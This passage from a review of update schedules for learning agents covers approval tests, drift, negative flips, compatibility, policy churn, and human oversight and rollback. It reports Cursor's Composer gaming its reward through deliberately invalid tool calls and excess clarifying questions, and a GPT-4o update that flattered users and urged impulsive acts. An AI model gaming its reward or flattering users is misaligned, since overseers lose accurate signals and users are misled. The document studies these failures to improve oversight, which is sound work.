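These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many tests there are. If $\delta$ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of ever approving an update that brings no improvement is then at most 5%, provided each test is valid for the data it uses.

Later improvements become hard to recognise. In one calculation, a test at the 5% level with up to 512 observations detects a modest gain 29% of the time. When the same test is limited to the tenth test's share of the lifetime error allowance, it detects that gain less than 5% of the time, and no possible test could detect it more than 15% of the time. If there is a limit to how strong the evidence from any one test can be, a lifetime guarantee provably allows only a finite number of updates on average, so the agent eventually stops changing.

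Wu and colleagues then compared the lifetime budget with allowing every test a 5% error rate, in four synthetic settings of 2,000 runs each. The budget reduced the share of runs with at least one wrong approval from 3–4% to 0.2% or less, but nearly all the errors it prevented were updates that had no effect. It also blocked useful updates, so its runs ended with lower performance. In another experiment, where the agent chose settings for a numerical method, releasing updates after a quick screening led to harmful approvals in 76.5% of runs. Both the 5% tests and the lifetime budget reduced this to zero. For these agents, testing each update properly on new data prevented most of the damage, and the stricter budget added little protection.

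A valid test can also prevent learning. Ma and Wu simulated a robot that met ten pushing tasks in turn, and allowed 2,000 trials to check each update. One common type of test approved nothing, because with a margin of 0.05 and three comparisons it needs 4,229 paired trials per comparison, even if the old skills haven't changed. A better test needs 117, because it uses the fact that the old and updated versions rarely differ on old tasks. This test made no wrong approvals, but the robot still failed to adopt a good update in 60% of the rounds that offered one.

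The robot's final success rate was 60% with this better test and 31% without any updates. Retraining on old and new examples together, with no approval test, reached 100%. This result is a weak argument for dropping approval tests, because the simulated tasks were simple and retraining on old examples happened to prevent forgetting completely. The results do show that an approval rule with no recorded errors may still be bad. Ma and Wu recommend reporting missed opportunities alongside wrong approvals.

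Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, find a ceiling on what an approval rule can accept. They study agents that change their own instructions, code and tools while the language model stays the same. Their rule tolerates some change on tasks the agent already handles, and treats all of it as a possible loss. An update must fix enough failures to outweigh that loss and the measurement error. If $Z$ is the share of tasks the agent fails, $\delta$ the tolerated change and $\varepsilon$ the total measurement error, the rule can approve nothing once the average reward reaches

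$$1 - (1-Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon$$

With 10% failures, a tolerance of 0.05 and an error of 0.03, the ceiling is 0.925 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can rise above it if the operator measures each update's actual losses instead of assuming the worst case. Below the ceiling, the guaranteed gains of successive updates add up, as long as the total permitted error across all tests stays within a fixed limit.

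### When the ranking of versions changes

All of these guarantees about future performance are based on past data. Feng and colleagues tested theirs under conditions that change over time. In one simulation, performance rose and fell, but every proposal stayed worse than the deployed version. The error-controlled rule correctly approved almost nothing. Its comparisons remained valid because the ranking of the versions did not change.

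In another, the proposals were again worse on average, but they improved when the deployed version got worse and declined when it got better, so they were sometimes ahead. The rule approved an average of 1.8 versions and ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, against 0.773 for never updating, because it tested proposals while they were ahead and kept them after they fell behind. The gap of 0.14 partly reflects where in the cycle the run stopped. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 0.687 with the rule and 0.712 without updates.

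If one version is better in winter and another in summer, whether an approval counts as an error depends on the date. A bigger budget or a stricter test would not fix this. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions stays reasonably constant before using their rules.

An agent can also change the ranking through its own updates. A news agent that starts to feature more sport may attract readers who like sport, so its later clicks come from a different audience. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent that can modify itself only through tests with a fixed error budget. The agent logs every decision and how much of the budget it used, so an auditor can reconstruct how each change came about. But Sengupta leaves open, as a conjecture, whether the guarantees still hold when the agent's updates alter the data used to judge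 them. Cai and colleagues can guarantee gains under drift only after subtracting the accumulated drift, so no guaranteed gain remains if users' tasks shift faster than the updates improve the agent.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, takes a different approach. The method no longer tries to limit bad approvals and instead limits the average loss over the whole run. It follows several approval strategies at once, ranging from one that approves everything to one that trusts no version at all, and shifts weight towards those that have recently done well:

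$$w_{t,j} \propto w_{t-1,j}\; e^{-\lambda\, \ell_{t-1,j}}$$

Here $w_{t,j}$ is the weight of strategy $j$ in period $t$, $\ell_{t-1,j}$ is its loss in the previous period, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights change.

The program may also abstain for a fixed penalty, for example by referring the patient to a doctor. If conditions drift by no more than a known amount per period, the operator can choose $\lambda$ so that the average loss stays below the abstention penalty plus a margin. In the simulations, that margin was 60% of the penalty, so the guarantee is fairly loose.

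No single strategy was best in all four simulated settings, but the version of Feng's method that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in each. Feng also tested the method on models that predict deaths in hospital, using intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019. The loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and Feng's method averaged about 0.08. On ten years of restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, the unchanged model got steadily worse, and Feng's method did almost as well as repeated testing, the best strategy there.

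The method needs someone to take over when the program abstains, a correct label for every monitored case, and a known limit on drift. It also changes the policy with every batch of data, because the deployed program is a mixture of versions whose weights shift each time. An auditor would therefore never have one fixed version to test. Operators who need few policy changes would choose a different rule from those who need protection against drift.

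### The number of changes and the quality of the rule

The bio-creep simulations don't show whether fewer policy changes are safer, because none of them changed only the pace of updates while keeping the approval rule the same. The rule that led to 9.9 versions did worse than the one that led to 2.0, but the two rules also used different comparisons. With growing data, approving 39 versions led to a slightly better final program and much better average performance than approving 3.2.

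*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. A language model repeatedly proposed changes to its own instructions, and an approval rule decided which to keep. An update qualified if it improved accuracy on maths problems by at least two percentage points and lost no more than two on general-knowledge questions. Every rule had the same evaluation budget. The counts below are totals over three runs.

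| Approval rule | Updates accepted | Of these, not qualifying | Change in maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three maths tasks and a small control check | 22 | 18 | −0.8 points |
| Same check, then all tasks | 4 | 0 | +7.5 points |
| All tasks for every candidate | 3 | 0 | +5.3 points |
| Stop testing once the evidence is strong enough | 3 | 0 | +11.2 points |

The weakest rule accepted the most updates and was the only one to end with a score below its starting point. Two other rules accepted three updates each, but one gained 5.3 points and the other 11.2, probably because the second rule's tests used less of the budget and left enough for 12 rounds of proposals instead of four. With only three runs, that difference is barely larger than chance variation. The results fit the view that wrongly approved updates cause the harm, and that a high number of approvals is often a sign of a rule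 that approves updates too easily.

Even the best of these rules allows bio-creep, because it compares each candidate with the current version. Three updates could each lose two points on general knowledge and still qualify. In the experiment, general-knowledge accuracy rose slightly instead.

The number of updates still matters in itself because it affects how much evidence each test has. Suppose the news site wants at most a 5% chance of any wrong approval in ninety days and uses only data collected since the last test. With 89 nightly tests, each has a permitted error of 0.056%. With four evenly spaced tests, each has a permitted error of 1.25% and about 22 times as much data. The higher permitted error also means that each test needs only a little over half as much data to detect an improvement of the same size. With four tests, the site can therefore detect much smaller gains at the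 same overall risk, though it has to wait longer for them. It loses this advantage if its engineers try 89 candidates on the same test data and release the four with the highest scores.

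## Stability for the people and systems that rely on the agent

An update can pass its approval test and still cause trouble, because the new version may make its mistakes in different situations. *Stability* is how well someone who knows one version's behavior can predict the next version's. It is separate from average performance. An agent that improves every month may still surprise its users each time, and a poor agent is perfectly stable if it never changes.

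### Negative flips

Suppose a program sorts 1,000 patients into sick and healthy. The old version gets 900 right and the new one 920, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and a *positive flip* is the reverse. The accuracy figures fix only the difference between the two numbers, which is 20:

| Negative flips | Positive flips | Patients whose result changed |
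|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 72 | 92 | 164 |
| 80 | 100 | 180 |

The new version makes 80 mistakes, so there can be at most 80 negative flips. In that worst case, it corrects all 100 old mistakes and makes 80 new ones. The middle row shows what to expect if the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, since 90% of the new version's mistakes would then fall on patients the old version judged correctly.

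*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the *negative flip rate* as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\text{new}} \ne y_i,\; \hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer for case $i$ and $\hat y_i$ is a version's answer. In the table, the rate ranges from 0 to 8%. Because it can never exceed the new version's error rate, it makes accurate models look stable. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore adds a second measure, the share of the new version's mistakes that are negative flips. In the middle row, that share is 90%.

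An update can also make a model less robust to attack, and *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts these cases separately from losses of accuracy. When there is no single right answer, as when an agent chooses a news story, the operator can only count how often the choice changes.

### When a better agent makes the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update should be compatible with what users have learned. Its example is a doctor who uses a program that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. She doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions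 that she would not have made before.

In one experiment, online workers played a game for money with an AI assistant called Marvin. In each round, Marvin judged whether an object was defective, and the worker could either accept its answer or use a tool that was always right. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the tool earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so workers who always accepted its answer earned nothing on average. To make money, they had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

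After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, its mistakes kept the same pattern. In another, the pattern narrowed, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so there were no new errors. In a third, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. The first two updates, which were compatible, raised the team's earnings. The incompatible update left the team worse off than no update, although earnings settled again once the workers learned the new pattern.

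The payments help explain why. A worker who knows exactly when to trust Marvin earns 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, but accepting one unexpected mistake costs 16 cents. The result therefore depends on mistakes having serious consequences, as they do in medicine but not on a news site. The game also gave workers immediate feedback. Doctors often don't get this, so they might take much longer to notice the new pattern.

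Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and calculated a *compatibility score*, the share of the first model's correct answers that the second also got right. Across two kinds of model and three tasks (predicting reoffending, loan default and deaths in hospital), the scores ranged from 40% to 76%, though the second model was better overall each time. Most updates add far less data, so a typical operator would probably see higher scores.

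People may not notice when an update makes an agent worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a simulated agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Although the researchers had warned them that updates could do harm, people who watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42% of the time when the new policy was worse overall. Among people who watched a board where the two policies' scores differed most, 73% of choices were correct.

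That method would help explain an update to users, but the researchers could pick the most revealing board because they knew the true scores. An operator whose reward measure misses a fault would not know which examples to show.

### Updates to language models

*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in language models after even the slightest changes to how they were trained. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some cases between successive versions of open models such as Llama and Phi. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Rates were also high for summarising text, where the score is continuous and small changes register as flips.

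Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single changed answer may be chance. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was too large to be chance. In all nine comparisons, the models got reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, the average score on hard maths problems rose by 7.3 points, but the model became reliably worse at 6% of them.

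Their results also show what a user avoids by skipping a version. The table gives the percentage of questions with a reliable change in either direction:

| Test | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Sum of both steps | GPT-5.4 directly to 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 13.2 | 12.0 | 25.2 | 15.6 |
| Hard maths | 23.0 | 24.0 | 47.0 | 15.0 |
| Following instructions | 19.7 | 20.0 | 39.7 | 24.0 |

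The second update reversed some of the changes from the first, so a user who moved directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer changes to adjust to. This is fairly direct evidence that fewer updates can mean more stability. But that user would also have missed GPT-5.5, which had the highest maths score of the three at 53.0%, compared with 45.7% for GPT-5.4 and 48.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, so the updates would probably cause fewer changes on easier everyday tasks.

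Returning to an old version can be more disruptive than the original update. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged how relevant documents were to a search. With one set of instructions, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

### Policy churn

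A single version of a learning agent can result from millions of small training updates. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how much each update changes the behaviour of agents that learn Atari video games. These agents use a neural network to estimate the value of every action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. A single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states.

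More than 50 specialists, including three inventors of the original method, guessed how many updates a 10% change in the policy would take. Their median guess was 1,000. Over a full run of ten million updates, the agent changes its preferred action about a million times in each state.

Most of these changes don't seem to improve the agent. In the game Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed at each update after the score had stopped rising. Many different policies can earn the same reward, so an agent's behaviour can keep changing while its score stays the same.

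The churn most likely comes from noisy training combined with a network whose weights affect every state at once. An update based on 32 observations shifts the estimates for every state, and even a small shift can reverse the order of two nearly tied actions. Churn dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the deep network with a linear model.

Churn can also help an agent learn, because an agent whose preferred actions keep changing tries many of them. When Schaul and colleagues removed both deliberate exploration and most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. But the agent needed far less churn than training produced. It kept most of the benefit when a separate copy of the network, refreshed about every 1,000 updates, chose the actions. At a churn of 10% per update, the network in training changes its preferred action in a given state about 100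 times between refreshes, while the acting copy changes it at most once. Deploying a new policy less often can therefore hide most of the churn from users, though each refresh may still bring a large change.

Another remedy is to reduce churn during training. In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) found churn in several other common learning methods, including PPO, which is supposed to limit how far the policy moves at each step. PPO applies that limit only to states in the current batch of training data, so behaviour in other states can change more. The errors can also compound, because shifted value estimates change which actions look best, and those actions then influence the next update.

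Their method, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's output on a second, randomly chosen batch. For value estimates $Q$ with weights $\theta_t$, training minimises

$$L(\theta_t, B_{\text{train}}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{(s,a)\in B_{\text{ref}}} \big(Q_{\theta_t}(s,a) - Q_{\theta_{t-1}}(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $B_{\text{train}}$ is the batch the agent is learning from, $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the second batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

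CHAIN reduced churn and usually raised the reward. For example, with a PPO network four times wider than usual, a simulated four-legged robot scored 4,917 with CHAIN's penalty and 3,014 without it. Results were mixed on a few tasks, such as one of the large mazes. This is consistent with the findings of Schaul and colleagues, who removed churn from the agent's actions along with its other exploration, because CHAIN only dampens churn. Tang and Berseth did not measure whether CHAIN made the agent easier for people to predict.

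### Software, other agents and traffic lights

Software often depends on details that a person would overlook. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. Such differences may break a program that expects an exact format.

Programs that rely on a language model can be slow to adapt. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that replaced a language model its provider had shut down. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. Of these late replacements, 45% looked like planned changes and didn't mention a breakage, so not all of the programs had visibly failed. But some had failed without anyone noticing, including an app for identifying animal breeds that returned "Golden Retriever"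 every time.

Developers seem more likely to replace a service on time when they have longer notice of its shutdown. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of replacements came late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Replacing the Assistants API also required developers to rewrite their code instead of changing a name, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. These were shutdowns rather than online learning, but when an agent learns continuously, the programs around it get no warning of its changes.

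*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that developers pin their software to one model version where they can, and rerun their tests after every update. Pinning lets them choose when to change, but only until the provider retires the version. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that one company, Tursio, took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, and that a structured procedure later cut the migration time to a couple of weeks. Even with that procedure, if a new model arrived every two weeks, Tursio's engineers would be migrating continuously.

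Other learning agents have to adapt too. Suppose the news site has a second agent that chooses which stories to send to readers' phones. If the front-page agent starts featuring football stories, readers will already have seen them and will stop tapping on alerts about them. This is drift for the second agent, and when that agent adapts, it may change what readers want from the front page. The guarantees for the learning schedules described earlier rely on old clicks staying informative, so they don't cover two agents that keep adapting to each other.

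One way to limit this is for each agent to change more slowly while the others are changing. *RELIC* (2026), a work on planning with several agents, includes a program that uses such a rule. At the start of a run, an agent has a 72% chance of making a beneficial change if none of its neighbours are changing, and about a 25% chance if all of them are. This example doesn't show how much readapting disrupts real systems.

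In physical systems, the transition itself can be costly even when both policies are good. Ma and colleagues, whose road junction simulation appeared earlier, distinguish the cost of learning something unfamiliar from the cost of adjusting what is already there. At a junction, the first might be congestion while engineers set up new equipment, and the second a delay while they update existing software. Because of such costs, a new policy has to stay in use long enough to pay off:

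$$g \times D > K$$

where $g$ is the daily gain from the new policy, $D$ is the number of days it stays in use, and $K$ is the cost of the transition. If new signal timings save drivers 20 hours a day in total but cause 300 hours of delay when they are introduced, they pay off after 15 days. If the operator replaces them after ten, drivers have lost 100 hours. The same calculation applies to the time that users need to relearn an agent, and it favours longer intervals between updates when each gain is small.

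### Fewer changes or more compatible ones

Instead of updating less often, an operator can train each new version to agree with the old one where the old one was right. Bansal and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$L_c = L(x, y, h_2) + \lambda_c\,\mathbf{1}\big(h_1(x) = y\big)\,L(x, y, h_2)$$

Here $h_1$ is the old model, $h_2$ is the new one and $y$ is the right answer for case $x$. With $\lambda_c = 1$, a mistake by the new model counts double if the old model got the case right. Raising $\lambda_c$ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but high compatibility could require a substantial loss.

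Later researchers developed other methods. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* explores combining several models into one, which reduces flips, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) blends the weights of the old and new models. For language models, *MUSCLE* trains a small added component to preserve the old model's correct answers. It reduced the negative flip rate by about 41% in one test of an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), other methods limit the negative flip rate during training, or keep the old model running and choose between its answer and the new model's case by case.

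The developer can also protect the cases that matter to a particular person. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. But personalization also creates more versions for an auditor to test.

Compatibility training addresses the problem more directly than a limit on the number of updates, since one incompatible update was enough to hurt the teams in Bansal and colleagues' game. A limit is still needed because negative flips can add up over many updates, like the leakage described earlier. Frequent updates also leave less time to explain each change, and Bansal and colleagues doubt that busy experts would accept being retrained repeatedly. The best combination for most users is probably infrequent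 updates, each trained for compatibility with the version they know, though urgent corrections should not have to wait for the next update.

The main objection to compatibility is that it can preserve old errors. Bansal and colleagues tried a penalty that trained the new model to imitate all of the old model's outputs, and noted that this also encourages it to copy mistakes. The penalty in the formula above avoids this because it applies only where the old model was right. It also gave better results on all three tasks.

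That protection depends on how the operator defines "right". A site that judges its news agent by clicks alone, for example, may count hiding health stories from older readers as correct behaviour, and compatibility training will then help to preserve it. Measuring agreement between versions makes the problem worse, because every correction counts as a loss of stability. Operators should therefore remove known faults from the cases that the new version has to match. They also need to tell users about each correction, because people may have learned to work around the fault.

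## Human approval, monitoring and reversal of changes

Human oversight of a learning agent means people can approve a change before it reaches users, notice its effects afterwards, and undo it if it does harm. Frequent updates nearly always make approval harder. How they influence people's ability to notice a change's effects and undo it depends more on the agent and how many people use it.

A reviewer who spends a full 40-hour week on one agent has about 170 hours per version if versions come out monthly, under six hours if they come out nightly, 71 minutes if they come out every five hours, and 29 minutes if they come out every two hours. If a proper review takes a day, she can't keep up with nightly or faster releases, so she has to delay them or let most through based on automated tests. If she lets them through, her approval is a formality, because nothing she can do in 29 minutes is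 likely to change the decision. An outsider can better judge whether this has happened by checking how often reviewers reject a version than by checking whether they signed for each one.

Whether people notice an effect depends on how long it takes to show and how much data they have. Suppose 10% of an agent's replies annoy users, and an update raises this to 10.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the operator needs about 160,000 replies from each version. A service with 400 million requests a day collects that many in about a minute. A health trial with 79 participants and two decisions a day for ten weeks produces only about 11,000 decisions, too few to reliably detect such a small rise.

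To undo a change, the operator needs a saved copy of an acceptable version. If updates are frequent and the fault is new, going back one version loses only a few hours of improvement. But an online learner starts learning again as soon as the operator restores it, and it will probably pick up the same fault if the reward that caused it is still in place. People therefore still need to repair the cause, though rollback gives them time to do it.

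### Cursor's new versions every few hours

The makers of Cursor, a code editor now named Grok Build, have described two agents that learn from live use at this pace. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and she can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how Tab learns from more than 400 million requests a day.

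In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The agent therefore does best by staying silent whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

The pace of updates comes from the training method. A *policy gradient* method makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward. It estimates which way to adjust the weights $\theta$ from

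$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The actions have to come from $\pi_\theta$, the policy that the method is adjusting. After one adjustment the policy is different, so the old suggestions are no longer a valid sample, and the team has to deploy the new version to get fresh ones. Deploying a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 versions a day. The schedules with few policy changes described earlier avoid this because they keep learning from old data.

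The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but saw fewer that they didn't accept. The comparison covers the whole training run, so it doesn't show whether any single update made things worse.

The second agent, Composer, writes and edits code on instruction. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that they released a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turn users' responses into rewards, and adjust all the model's weights. They then run automated tests on the new version, including the company's CursorBench, and deploy it if they find no significant regressions. They describe no step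 where a person approves the version. People exercise judgement earlier, when they choose the tests and define the reward.

The team also ran A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions. With the improved Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these figures.

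### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer calls tools that read files or run commands. At first, the team discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example carried no penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

The other behaviour was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Some of these questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. The team noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

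Both behaviours are evidence against such frequent updates. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward gaming is a greater risk in live training, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data, converts them into a signal or calculates the reward. Automated tests for a significant regression from the previous version also allow bio-creep, in which small declines pass each test but add up. If each version edited 1% less often than the one before, every version might pass, but the edit rate would fall by 29% after a week of five-hourly releases.

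The same case also gives some support to learning from live use. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas real users who want their code written will complain. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempt to game the reward becomes, in effect, a bug report. Because the cycle is short, a corrected reward can also start to influence the live agent within hours.

This argument works best for faults that users notice and dislike. A programmer can see that the agent keeps asking questions instead of writing code. She is less likely to notice a security weakness in code that runs correctly, and if she keeps the code, the reward may encourage more code like it. Slower releases would not have removed either of Composer's faults, because both came from the reward. But they might have made the drop in editing easier to see, as one large change between versions instead of dozens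 of small ones.

The five-hour cycle also depends on quick feedback. Most users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and hear from users only every few hours. Feedback will then often arrive after the version that did the work is no longer in use.

### GPT-4o, an update that people had time to review

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much less often, releasing five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. People reviewed each update before release, but one still went badly wrong.

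According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update of April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

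Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

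The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge such tests, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users would therefore tend to pass. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement about the incident, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

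OpenAI did better at noticing and undoing the change. It began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Users had the faulty version for up to five days.

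If OpenAI had been releasing a version every five hours, it would have released about 14 more between Thursday and Sunday, and almost five more during the rollback. An operator releasing versions at that pace has to be able to stop the learning before restoring an old version. It also has to know which old version is free of the fault. This was easy for OpenAI because the previous version had been in service for weeks.

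A long interval gives reviewers time, but they also need the right tests and the authority to stop a release. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected little change, so users had no particular reason to watch for it.

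### Health trials that set the schedule in advance

Some health apps update their agents at times that the investigators set in advance. One, Oralytics, encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Sensors in an electric toothbrush record each session, and an agent decides twice a day whether to send a prompt before the usual brushing time. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which 79 participants each used the app for 70 days. The agent updated its policy every Sunday morning, so each participant encountered about ten versions.

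US rules for publicly funded trials require investigators to register a treatment in advance, and the agent is part of the treatment. If staff adjusted it by hand partway through the trial, other scientists could not tell exactly what the participants had received. The university's ethics board approved the study protocol, and the agent then updated itself on schedule without a new decision each week.

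Approving a procedure is more meaningful if the procedure limits what the agent can become. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, give the function that turns the agent's estimate of a prompt's benefit, $x$, into a probability of sending it:

$$\rho(x) = L_{\min} + \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{\big[1 + c\,e^{-bx}\big]^k}$$

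The constants $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the shape of the curve. Because the agent is uncertain about $x$, it averages $\rho(x)$ over the plausible values. Whatever the agent learns, the probability of a prompt stays between $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$. If these were 0.2 and 0.8, for example, no update could stop prompts or make them certain. The investigators chose limits mainly to get enough data on both options, but the limits also cap the size of any policy change. Staff also checked every day whether anyone was receiving too many or too few prompts.

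All participants shared one policy, so there was only one version to oversee each week. Sharing a policy did not reduce the benefit when Trella and colleagues re-simulated the trial. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with the shared policy and 69.4 seconds with a separate policy for each person.

### What happens when the software fails

The Oralytics team also decided in advance what the system would do when something broke. Every morning, the agent scheduled prompts for the next 70 days instead of just that day, so that each phone had a schedule to fall back on. The table shows how often the team needed each of its three fallbacks.

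| Failure | Fallback | Days | People affected each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's server went down | Use the last schedule that reached the phone | 4 | 23–24 |
| The agent could not read its database | Choose prompts at random with probability 0.5 | 3 | 1–5 |
| Data from the app did not arrive | Store the data point but leave it out of updates | 8 | 1 |

Because of these fallbacks, the staff didn't have to invent a response during a failure, and participants kept receiving prompts. ChatGPT's engineers could return to a version they knew, but an agent's operator may not always have a good earlier version. A simple fallback policy that people have approved beforehand gives the operator a safe policy to switch to.

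The app MiWaves, which aims to reduce cannabis use among young adults, updated its agent daily. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports on its trial with 122 participants. If an update failed, the agent kept its last working policy. This happened when the computer ran out of memory during an update, and the next day's update succeeded.

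The monitoring systems for the Oralytics and MiWaves apps sorted problems by urgency. Red problems threatened participants' experience or the data's scientific value, yellow problems interfered with the agent's learning or choices, and green problems only had to be recorded so that analysts could account for them later. Automatic emails alerted the engineers to yellow problems in both trials and to red problems in MiWaves, while Oralytics staff checked for red problems by hand.

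People still found faults that checks on the agent would have missed. Oralytics staff noticed that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. The agent was working properly, but another program had not waited long enough for the agent's schedules and had sent blank ones to some phones. On the first day of the MiWaves trial, staff removed several fraudulent participants, but the agent did not receive the change and gave some people treatments meant for others. Engineers corrected this within a day. Neither fault came from a policy change, so updating the policy less often would not have prevented them.

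### What investigators and patients gain

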